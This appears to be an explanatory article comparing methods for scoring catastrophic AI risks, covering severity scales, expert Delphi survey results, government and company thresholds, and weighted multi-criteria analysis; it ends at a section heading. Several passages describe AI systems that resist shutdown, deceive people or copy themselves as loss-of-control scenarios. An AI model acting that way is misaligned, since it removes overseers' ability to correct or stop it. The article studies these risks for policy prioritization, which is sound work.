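# Methods for scoring and comparing catastrophic risks from advanced AI

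## What is compared: catastrophic AI risks, dimensions and scales

A catastrophic AI risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm from building or using advanced AI systems. The harms that researchers consider include a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help, an AI system that its developers can no longer shut down, and a government that uses AI to make its own rule permanent. Researchers, governments and AI companies have devised several methods for scoring and comparing such risks. The methods share a small vocabulary, most of it from ordinary risk management, but their users disagree widely about how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

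### Why anyone compares these risks

The practical reason to compare risks is that there are too many to address at once. A regulator has a limited number of inspectors, a safety team can run only so many tests before a release, and a legislature can take up only a few subjects in a session. Peter Slattery and colleagues found 1,725 documented AI risks in 74 frameworks, most of which fitted into 24 groups. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about those 24 groups in a survey led from MIT. Their case for ranking the groups draws on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that organizations have to triage because resources are finite and risks vary in severity. OpenAI reasons similarly in its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy on which abilities of its models call for special safeguards.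 The company sets a high bar for harm there so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

Catastrophic AI risks are hard to compare partly because they have different causes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where people deliberately do harm with AI; misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not want; and systemic risks, which emerge as AI spreads through an economy or political order without any one party intending the result.

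The risks also differ in speed. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) separates acute risks, sudden events such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which gradually damage the economy, security or way of life over years. It classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic, and officials assess it by a separate method. AI itself therefore does not appear on the government's main risk chart, but officials must consider how it worsens the acute risks that do, such as cyberattacks.

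Risks also differ in whom they harm and what evidence exists for them. The MIT panel judged AI users and the general public to be the most exposed, and assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to developers and governments. Fraud with faked video and audio already happens daily, so investigators can count cases. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent, but they had no past cases to count and relied on judgment alone.

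### Three cases

Three scenarios span much of this variety.

In an AI-assisted biological attack, a malicious person or group uses an AI model to help make a pathogen and then releases it. Other people may use the same model for useful medical research. Analysts have some record of natural epidemics to reason from, and they can measure the damage in familiar units, such as the number of illnesses and deaths.

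In a sudden loss of control, the people responsible for a highly capable AI system quickly lose the ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down. This can happen without anyone intending harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, lists misalignment, deception by the model and self-improvement among the possible causes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

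In a lasting concentration of power, a small group, perhaps a government or a company, uses advanced AI to gain control of society that nobody else can undo. Grey and Segerie mention AI-enabled surveillance, which could support authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people, and at the extreme a totalitarian regime that no one can remove. This risk is the hardest of the three to score because it could take years and could happen with few deaths and no fall in national income.

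### The vocabulary

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. In Chin's analysis of the biological case, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities. Chin adopts the formal definition of *risk*, "effect of uncertainty on objective", which analysts usually describe in terms of a source, a possible event, its consequences and its likelihood. The possibility that someone uses the model to start a deadly outbreak is a risk. If no one with bad intentions could ever access the model, the hazard would remain, but the risk of an attack would be close to zero.

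*Likelihood* is the chance that an event happens within a stated period. UK Government officials, for example, put the chance of a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5 to 25 percent. Their figures give the chance of at least one occurrence within five years for non-malicious risks and within two years for malicious ones. The length of the period matters because a 5 percent chance over two years becomes about 12 percent over five if the yearly chance stays constant. *Severity* is the amount of harm if the event happens. The same pandemic scenario has an impact score of 5, the highest possible.

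A *dimension* is any attribute people use to describe or rate risks, such as deaths, speed or reversibility. It becomes a *criterion* when someone uses it to make a decision. For example, the expected number of deaths from an attack is a criterion for a company that applies extra safeguards only when that number exceeds a threshold.

Ratings usually use an *ordinal scale*, which gives the order of its levels but not the distances between them. An *anchor* is the concrete description that defines a level. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the fatality anchors are 9 to 40 deaths for level 2 and 201 to 1,000 for level 4. The upper limit for level 4 is 25 times that for level 2, although the level number only doubles.

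A *weight* is a number that sets how much a change on one criterion counts relative to a change on another. If an analyst gives deaths a weight of 2 and economic loss a weight of 1, one step up the scale of deaths counts as much as two steps up the scale of losses. *Aggregation* means combining ratings into one result. With those weights, a risk that scores 3 on deaths and 5 on losses totals 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. A risk that scores 5 on deaths and 1 on losses also totals 11, although it would kill far more people. Analysts also aggregate across people, for instance by taking the mean of a panel's ratings.

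### How much harm is catastrophic

The published thresholds for the top of the scale lie very far apart.

| Source and term | People | Money | Other harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saeri and colleagues (MIT Delphi study), "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Civilization-scale harm to things such as democratic norms |
| UK Government, 2025 register, impact level 5 | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | Further scales, such as disruption of essential services |
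| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, "systemic risk" | More than 50 deaths in a single incident | $1 billion in a single incident | No figure |
| Chin, "catastrophic risk" | Several million deaths, as an example | No figure | Severe disruption of the global social and political order |
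| Grey and Segerie, "catastrophic risks" | About 10% of the world's population affected | No figure | Humanity can eventually recover |

Each British figure is a reference point for one kind of harm. Officials score seven kinds and combine them, so a thousand deaths alone do not put a risk in the top row of the chart. The 2026 register, published in July, appears to keep the same scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives figures for a "moderate" risk that match level 3 of the 2025 version (up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties, and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds).

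OpenAI has two thresholds for two purposes. The lower one is in the document covering its legal obligations, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The higher one, in the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, reflects the company's own view of the most serious risks. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The higher threshold may also change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework to its Astra model on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra*.

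Grey and Segerie's 10 percent threshold refers to people affected, so it is much easier to meet than a threshold based on deaths alone. One of their historical examples, the 1918 influenza pandemic, killed 50 to 100 million people. That was roughly 3 to 6 percent of the people then alive, so the pandemic meets the threshold only if the sick count along with the dead. Ten percent of humanity today is more than 800 million people.

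An AI-assisted biological attack that killed 20,000 people in Britain and cost £30 billion would reach the top British level for both deaths and economic cost, and would pass both of OpenAI's thresholds for deaths. It would not be catastrophic on the MIT panel's scale, where it would fall short of both a million deaths and $100 billion. It would also kill far fewer than Chin's several million people, and unless it affected many more people than it killed, it would fall far short of a tenth of the world's population.

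The definitions can't be ranked from lenient to strict, so a reader can't simply convert one into another. The MIT scale's threshold for a catastrophe is hundreds of times higher than that of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* for deaths, but lower for financial losses. A cyberattack that kills nobody and costs $150 billion is a catastrophe on the MIT scale, but arguably falls short of the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's framework. If the losses fell mostly outside Britain, the attack might also score low in the British register, because officials there look primarily at domestic impact.

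The ratio of dollars to deaths differs just as much. Pairing a million deaths with $100 billion works out at $100,000 per death, while pairing 50 deaths with $1 billion works out at $20 million. Neither OpenAI nor the MIT team presents its figures as the price of a life, but anyone who uses the thresholds to sort risks is in effect treating the paired amounts of harm as equally alarming.

The definitions disagree most about concentration of power. A regime that took permanent control without killing anyone or damaging the economy would meet none of the table's numerical thresholds for deaths or money. The MIT panel could still give it the highest rating, since "authoritarian lock-in" is one of the anchors for that level. The takeover would also fit Chin's clause about the political order. Under Grey and Segerie's definition, its size would depend on how many people the regime ruled.

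### Catastrophic and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Existential risks are the subset of catastrophic risks whose harm would be permanent. A plague that killed a third of humanity would be catastrophic, but the survivors might rebuild. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if no one died when it took power. A loss of control over AI could be existential or not, depending on whether people regained control in time.

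Sources also define "catastrophic" and "existential" risk differently. Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for disasters from which recovery is possible, so the two categories do not overlap. The U.S. Code defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A permanent dictatorship falls outside that definition, but it could qualify under the same statute as a global catastrophic risk, which covers events that significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale.

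Societies learn about most dangers from accidents and then improve their safeguards, but Grey and Segerie point out that an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. Analysts therefore cannot check an estimate of its likelihood against past cases, and any evidence has to come from smaller incidents, tests, models and expert judgment.

### Five ways to compare

People who have to choose among these risks use five main methods. Each suits a different question.

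1. Which risk would do the most harm? Experts rate every risk on one severity scale, as the MIT panel did.
2. Which risk is worst once every kind of harm counts? Analysts score deaths, economic loss, damage to institutions and so on separately, then add the scores with weights.
3. In what ways do the risks differ, and which safeguards suit each? Chin draws up a risk profile, a list of each risk's values on several dimensions, and leaves the values uncombined.
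4. Does a risk call for special treatment at all? Decision-makers set pass-or-fail criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI requires that the danger from a model's ability be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, and an ability that misses one of the five does not qualify.
5. Is the risk greater than society should accept? Analysts estimate the probability and size of the loss and set them against a tolerable level. MIT Sloan made that comparison with the MIT panel's estimates and described the risks as far above standard tolerability thresholds.

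## Rating every risk on one severity scale

The most direct way to compare different kinds of risk is to have experts rate them all on one severity scale. Researchers define each level, from negligible to catastrophic, by its effect on lives, money, rights and other things people value. Anyone can then use the ratings to rank an engineered pandemic against a permanent dictatorship.

### The case for a common scale

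Governments and companies rank AI risks whether or not they use a scale. A ministry that spends most of its AI safety budget on biological weapons has in effect judged them more important than loss of control. When officials use a common scale, they have to state how bad and how likely they think each outcome is, and others can challenge those judgments. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to put effort into safeguards in proportion to the expected harm. An organization can't follow that advice if it measures one risk in deaths and another in damage to elections.

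A common scale also helps to locate disagreements. If one expert fears bioweapons most and another fears loss of control, they may disagree about how likely each event is, how much harm it would do, or only what the words mean. If both assign probabilities to the same described levels of harm, a reader can see which of these they disagree about. Using such a scale, Saeri and colleagues found that their panel's scores for expected harm clustered around the middle, but that panelists differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. Panelists disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and power centralization, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

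Legislators are writing AI rules before anyone has data on how often AI systems escape human control. Earlier surveys mostly asked how dangerous AI is as a whole, which is little help to someone choosing between biosecurity and election security. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing deaths with voter suppression requires difficult judgments, but they considered a shared scale necessary because they could not otherwise have collected estimates across so many kinds of harm.

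### Where the levels come from

Saeri and colleagues adapted their scale from two earlier projects on incidents, which are reported cases of harm from AI systems. They took the kinds of harm from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), by Hoffmann and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hoffmann and Frase developed their framework while annotating about 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The framework separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, such as a broken arm, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering or a violation of rights. A child's distress at a violent video is intangible, and reasonable people may disagree about whether any harm occurred. Hoffmann and Frase left the severity of harm to future versions of the framework.

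Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, added the severity levels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate the harm described in incident reports in ten categories, with measurable criteria where possible. In spot checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20 percent of incidents, and more often in categories that depend on wording than in ones that depend on counts. Mylius meant the levels to show relative severity within each category, and did not claim that a given level is equally bad in all of them.

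Saeri and colleagues used the same ten areas of harm but had experts choose a single level for the whole outcome. Five of the areas are material: death and injury, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure and the environment. The other five are harmful content, discrimination, privacy, democratic norms, and human and civil rights. The anchors for four areas show how the levels work.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
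| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
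| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Data of more than 1 million people, up to collapse of privacy across a society |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion or more | Collapse of democracy worldwide, or a locked-in authoritarian regime | Total state surveillance, or loss of privacy worldwide |

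An outcome that involves several kinds of harm is rated by the highest level it reaches in any area, according to the chart notes from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. An outcome that reaches level 5 on privacy and level 1 on everything else is therefore catastrophic, while one that reaches level 4 in all ten areas is only severe. This rule avoids adding deaths to dollars. But it depends on each level being equally severe in every area, which Saeri and colleagues doubt.

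The biological attack in the earlier example kills 20,000 people and costs £30 billion, or about $40 billion. The deaths put it at level 4, but the cost doesn't fit any level, because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. The gap dates from the pilot, in which six experts completed the survey while thinking aloud. The draft put the start of catastrophic loss at $10 billion. The testers thought this was too low compared with the other anchors, and some existing risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but didn't add a sixth level, because it would have made the survey harder to answer.

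The anchors also affect the ratings of the other two running cases. An authoritarian takeover counts as severe, and as catastrophic only if the new regime is locked in or democracy collapses worldwide. A rater who considered a sudden loss of control an existential threat might rate it catastrophic before it had killed anyone.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a descendant of Mylius's scale to rate real incidents on five levels in 13 categories: the original ten plus psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Researchers could therefore compare some of the panel's expectations with later events on nearly the same scale. They could not do this for harm that builds up over many events, such as the loss of jobs, because the tracker rates single incidents.

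### How the panel rated the risks

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous or senior colleagues. The rounds also help clear up disagreements that arise only because experts read a definition differently.

The experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years of relevant professional experience or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues invited some directly, asked participants to nominate their own colleagues, and accepted volunteers. Of the 826 experts invited or nominated, 163 completed the survey. The response rate for volunteers is unknown.

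In September 2025 the panelists gave their initial ratings and could add reasons. In October they saw the distribution of everyone's ratings, along with the anonymous reasons, and could revise their own. They did the same in November. The survey form carried earlier answers forward, so panelists could leave a rating as it was. In total, 214 experts (79 percent) completed all three rounds.

The panelists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. This gives each risk informed raters, but comparing two risks also partly means comparing the groups who rated them.

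For each risk, panelists distributed 100 points over the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. One panelist, rating discrimination by AI systems, put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm. The panelist explained that biased systems for hiring, credit and criminal justice were spreading without adequate safeguards, and might shut whole groups out of jobs or housing. If Saeri and colleagues had asked for a single level, that panelist would presumably have answered "substantial", and the data would not have recorded the 30 percent chance of severe harm.

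The team then averaged the distributions of all the raters. An averaged distribution can be summarized in several ways, of which *mean severity* is the most compact. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five levels, then

mean severity = 1×p₁ + 2×p₂ + 3×p₃ + 4×p₄ + 5×p₅.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent of minor, 30 percent of substantial, 15 percent of severe and 5 percent of catastrophic. Its mean severity is 2.55 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Analysts can also look at the chance of catastrophe alone (5 percent) or the chance of substantial or worse harm (50 percent).

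The question asked about harm over five years and left some interpretation to the panelists, so they could reasonably add up the losses from many small events. Another panelist who rated discrimination thought it would be hard to keep its cost below $20 billion a year with practical safeguards. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which meets the threshold for a catastrophe without any single disaster.

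One panelist was also unsure what to compare the harm with, and gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, so patients from those groups are less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The panelist asked whether to count all of those deaths or only the ones that the likely alternative would have prevented. That alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance doesn't cover. Raters who answered this question differently could give different scores even if they agreed on all the facts.

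### What the panel found

The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under "business as usual", a scenario in which governments and organizations continue their existing practices but add no further safeguards against AI risks. It also gives the chance of catastrophe under "pragmatic mitigations", a scenario in which governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

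| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
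| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means the race between developers or states, which may lead them to release unsafe systems. The intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the whole profession might be from the truth.

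The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 percent: the panel gave 12 percent each for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11 percent each for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or higher.

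These figures are very high and easy to misread. The 21 percent chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks covers a financial loss of $100 billion or a collapse of privacy as well as a million deaths, so it is not the chance of a million deaths alone. The panel gave no separate estimate for deaths, but Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions".

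Readers also can't combine the 18 figures into one. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If all 18 were different labels for the same disaster, the chance would be 10 percent. The real categories overlap to an unknown degree, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against calculating an overall figure. Saeri and colleagues chose the 10 percent line as a convenient reference point and note that small changes to the anchors could move some risks across it. They describe all the probabilities as summaries of expert belief, which may be poorly calibrated.

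One of the 24 risks, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient, barely fits the scale because none of the ten areas covers harm to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues told raters to adapt the human and civil rights column. Many found this difficult, and the researchers left the results out of their main charts, warning that the low ratings do not show that the subject is unimportant.

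### The rows nearest to the three cases

No row in the survey matches any of the three running cases exactly, but some come close.

An AI-assisted biological attack belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, a category with a 21.0 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 12 percent with mitigations. That category also includes malware, autonomous weapons, and nuclear and chemical weapons, so the chance of a catastrophic biological attack alone must be lower, perhaps much lower. An AI system that helps someone make a pathogen also fits under dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues accept that the two categories overlap, and a rater could have had the same attack in mind when rating both.

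The row closest to a sudden loss of control is misalignment. The panel's estimate fell by 8 percentage points to 9 percent with mitigations, which implies about 17 percent under business as usual. Some of this may reflect slower or less dramatic failures, in which people could still have shut the system down. The dangerous capabilities row also covers part of the loss-of-control risk, because it includes an AI system's ability to deceive people and spread copies of itself.

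A lasting concentration of power corresponds to power centralization, at 18.0 percent under business as usual and 11 percent with mitigations. This match is the loosest of the three because the full category is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition covers inequality and control over AI systems but does not mention a permanent regime. A panelist might have been thinking of a dictatorship that nobody could remove, or of a few companies that kept most of the profits from AI.

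On these figures, the biological case ranks first, followed by power and then control, but the order is fragile. The intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5 percent) and power centralization (12.1 to 24.8 percent) mostly overlap. Different experts rated the three rows, and each row covers much besides the case in question. The panel's answers do support a weaker conclusion that is still useful for setting priorities. The specialists on each subject consider a catastrophe there a serious possibility within five years, and none of the three risks can be dismissed as negligible next to the others.

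### How the order depends on the statistic

Risks with nearly the same mean severity can have quite different chances of catastrophe. The five highest means lie between 3.44 and 3.49, but the chance of catastrophe for these risks ranges from 12.8 percent for false information to 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities.

Both statistics come from the same answers. The mean includes every level, so a risk can score highly because it is almost certain to do considerable harm, or because it has some chance of doing extreme harm. The panelist who gave discrimination 70 points for substantial harm and 30 for severe harm produced a mean of 3.3 with no chance of catastrophe. A rater who split the points 10, 20, 20, 30 and 20 across the five levels would also produce a mean of 3.3, but with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

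The published figures for false information and dangerous capabilities show this difference. Excluding catastrophic outcomes, which score 5, the mean severity is (3.44 − 5 × 0.128) / 0.872 = 3.21 for false information and (3.49 − 5 × 0.215) / 0.785 = 3.08 for dangerous capabilities. The panel thus expected false information to do somewhat more harm when the outcome isn't catastrophic, and dangerous capabilities to be much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

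Mean severity also treats all steps on the scale as equal. Moving one percentage point of probability from negligible to minor raises the mean as much as moving it from severe to catastrophic, although the latter could involve millions of deaths. The survey provides no basis for choosing whether catastrophe should have a value of 5, 10 or 1,000, and the choice affects the ranking. If catastrophe were changed from 5 to 10 and the other levels stayed the same, dangerous capabilities would score 4.57, weapons and cyberattacks 4.54, power centralization 4.37, competitive dynamics 4.32 and false information 4.08. This would eliminate the near tie and move power centralization above competitive dynamics.

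The choice of statistic depends on the purpose. An agency responsible for preventing the worst outcomes should look at the chance of catastrophe, while one that handles everyday damage may learn more from the mean or the chance of substantial harm. MIT's *Severity Rankings* sorts risks by the chance of catastrophe by default, but users can switch to the mean.

Axios took the five risks with the highest mean severity, sorted them by chance of catastrophe, and presented them as the five with the highest potential for catastrophe. False information doesn't belong on that list, because its chance of catastrophe is 12.8 percent, lower than that of misalignment (about 17 percent) or of governments failing to keep up with AI (about 14 percent). Axios also reported that the chances stayed above 10 percent with mitigations, which isn't true of competitive dynamics or false information.

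### What the experts worried about most

Saeri and colleagues also showed all the experts the full list of 24 risks and asked them to choose up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. This simpler question did not require experts to assign probabilities or consult the anchors. The team did not ask for a full ranking because ranking 24 items would have been tiring, and pilot testers found it artificial to rank anything beyond their top few.

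The experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8 percent), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1 percent). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each chosen by 21.6 percent. Weapons, power and dangerous capabilities ranked near the top both for severity and for how many experts chose them. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe risks but not among the five most chosen.

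The largest reported gap between the two rankings is for overreliance on AI, where people trust AI systems too much or become emotionally dependent on them. It ranked 8th among the experts' concerns but 20th by severity.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. People without specialist knowledge may worry more about subjects in the news, and this question, unlike the severity ratings, went to everyone. Or the experts may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. The definition of overreliance gives the second explanation some support. It mentions emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but psychological harm is not one of the ten areas, and its later addition to the incident tracker suggests that MIT's team noticed the omission too. A panelist who thought that millions of people would become lonelier and less able to think for themselves would have had trouble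 finding an anchor for that harm. The published figures don't rule out either explanation, but comparing the specialists' top-three choices with everyone else's would help to distinguish them.

### What the two scenarios say about mitigation

With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 of a level. The chance of catastrophe fell by 10 percentage points each for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment, which were among the largest falls.

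Saeri and colleagues caution against reading these falls as a measure of how treatable each risk is and spending money where the fall is largest, because a large fall could have at least three causes. The experts may believe that safeguards against the risk work well. They may know of safeguards that are already on the way. Or the estimate may have started higher and had more room to fall, since a 10-point drop is possible from 21 percent but not from 8 percent. The study's design does not separate these explanations.

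A risk's starting level does not fully explain how much mitigation reduced it. The catastrophe risk from power centralization began at 18.0 percent, higher than the 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics, but fell by only 7 points to 11 percent, while competitive dynamics fell by almost 10 points to 7 percent. Mitigation thus removed about two fifths of the risk from power centralization and more than half of the risk from competitive dynamics. The panelists' comments suggest a reason for the difference. One wrote that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to collect its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means.

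The panelists may have been imagining different measures. The survey described pragmatic mitigations in one sentence, as practical and cost-effective efforts by organizations and governments. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of national income would mean little even to specialists. One panelist may have pictured voluntary testing by companies and another an international treaty. The difference matters a great deal for competitive dynamics, because a treaty that all the major developers obeyed would remove most of the race by itself.

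The mitigation scenario also changes which risks stand out. Environmental harm and inequality are not among the five risks with the highest means under business as usual, but both are among the five that stay above 10 percent with mitigation. A policymaker could give them more attention because ordinary measures leave so much of the danger in place, or less attention because money spent on them seems to achieve little. Choosing between these responses would require knowing what specific measures cost and how much each would reduce the risk, and the survey asked about neither.

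## Scoring each kind of harm separately and adding the scores with weights

The MIT panel rated each outcome by its worst kind of harm, so its ratings left out the breadth of the damage. Analysts can account for breadth by scoring each kind of harm separately, weighting the scores and adding them. Decision theorists call this multi-criteria decision analysis. Governments have used it to decide where to bury nuclear waste and which national emergencies to prepare for.

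### The case for visible weights

Anyone who ranks an engineered pandemic against a permanent dictatorship has to decide how much lives count against political freedom. A single severity scale includes that decision in its anchors, so changing it requires running the survey again. With separate scores, the decision is expressed as weights that anyone can see and change. A legislator who thinks the analysts have undervalued democratic institutions can raise that weight, recalculate the totals in a minute, and see whether the disagreement affects the ranking and so needs to be resolved.

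The method also lets different people do the scoring and the weighting. Experts can score the harms they know best, with epidemiologists estimating how many people a pathogen would kill and political scientists assessing how a government might entrench itself. Their expertise doesn't settle how much a death should count against lost liberty, so ministers or a citizens' panel can set the weights. The MIT survey asked every expert to score and weight the harms in a single answer.

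Critics object that some harms should not be traded against each other at all. Supporters of weights answer that a budget trades them anyway.

### How the analysis works

An analyst first chooses the criteria, which should cover every harm that matters to the decision without counting any of them twice. An analyst who chose deaths, hospital admissions and pressure on hospitals would count the harm from an epidemic three times and leave out most of the harm from a coup, even before setting any weights. Specialists then score each risk on each criterion, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5 with a description of what each level means.

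Analysts next set the weights by comparing ranges of harm, a technique known as swing weighting. People often get weights wrong, and they can't usefully say how important deaths are compared with the economy without knowing how many deaths and how much money are involved. In swing weighting, the panel imagines every criterion at its lowest level and picks the one it would least like to see rise to its highest. If the panel picks deaths, that swing gets 100 points. If it thinks the full swing in political order would be 60 percent as bad, and the full swing in the economy 40 percent as bad, those get 60 and 40 points. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for deaths, 0.3 for political order and 0.2 for the economy.

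The weight given to each kind of harm should depend on the range its scale covers. The top level for deaths starts above 1,000 on the British register's scale and above a million on the MIT scale. A panel that switched from the first to the second would be comparing the same political upheaval with a far larger loss of life, so it should give deaths a higher weight. If it kept the weight at 0.5 because "deaths are half of what matters", it would in effect value each life less than before.

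The total for a risk is then

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where s₁ to sₙ are its scores on the n criteria and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, which are never negative and sum to 1. Finally, the analyst varies the weights and the doubtful scores to find out which changes would alter the ranking. This last step is called sensitivity analysis.

### Three risks and two sets of weights

The scores below are invented. The third risk is a loss of control in which an AI system kills many people and disrupts government before anyone can stop it.

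| Risk | Deaths | Economy | Political order | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted biological attack | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Concentration of power | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Sudden loss of control | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

With the first set of weights, the attack scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.4, and the concentration of power scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.6. The second set swaps the weights of deaths and political order, so the attack scores 2.6 and the concentration of power scores 3.4.

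Both risks score 3 on the economy, so that criterion doesn't affect which ranks first. The gap between their weighted totals is four times the difference between the weight on deaths and the weight on political order. If the economy keeps its weight of 0.2, the order reverses when the weight on deaths falls below 0.4. Two people who disagree about whether that weight should be 0.5 or 0.7 therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement to agree on this ranking, but two people at 0.35 and 0.45 do.

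The loss of control scores at least as high as the attack on every criterion and higher on two, so it ranks above the attack under any weights that count those two at all. It also ranks above the concentration of power unless the weight on deaths drops below 0.12, with the weight on the economy again at 0.2. Few people would accept weights that extreme, so anyone who doubts this result has more reason to question the scores than the weights.

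### What has to hold for the sum to make sense

Adding weighted scores is valid only if the value of a change on one criterion does not depend on the levels of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the mathematics in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text in decision analysis. An analyst can test the condition by asking a panel how much economic loss it would accept to prevent 1,000 deaths, first assuming that political order is intact and then that the government has been overthrown. If the answer changes, a simple sum does not accurately represent the panel's values.

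Reversibility does not meet the condition, because how much permanence matters depends on how bad the permanent harm is. An analyst could add it as a fourth criterion to score a permanent dictatorship as worse than one that lasts five years, but the weighted sum would then also give a leaked email address full points for permanence, because the leak can't be undone. Instead, the analyst could multiply the harm by its duration, or build duration into the anchors for political order, as the MIT team did when it rated a locked-in authoritarian regime above an ordinary takeover.

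Adding the scores also treats each step between levels as an equal increase in harm. Take a long failure of digital infrastructure that scores 4 on all three criteria. Its total is 4.0 under any weights, well above the attack's 3.4. But suppose each level is five times as bad as the one below, so that levels 1 to 5 stand for 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 units of harm. Under the first set of weights, the infrastructure failure is then worth 125 units and the attack about 318, so the order reverses even though the ratings and weights are the same. Adding the level numbers favors broad, fairly severe harm over extreme harm of one kind, which is a serious bias in a method for comparing catastrophes. The remedy is to ask the panel how much worse each level is than the one below, and to add those values instead of the level numbers.

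### How Britain combines its scores

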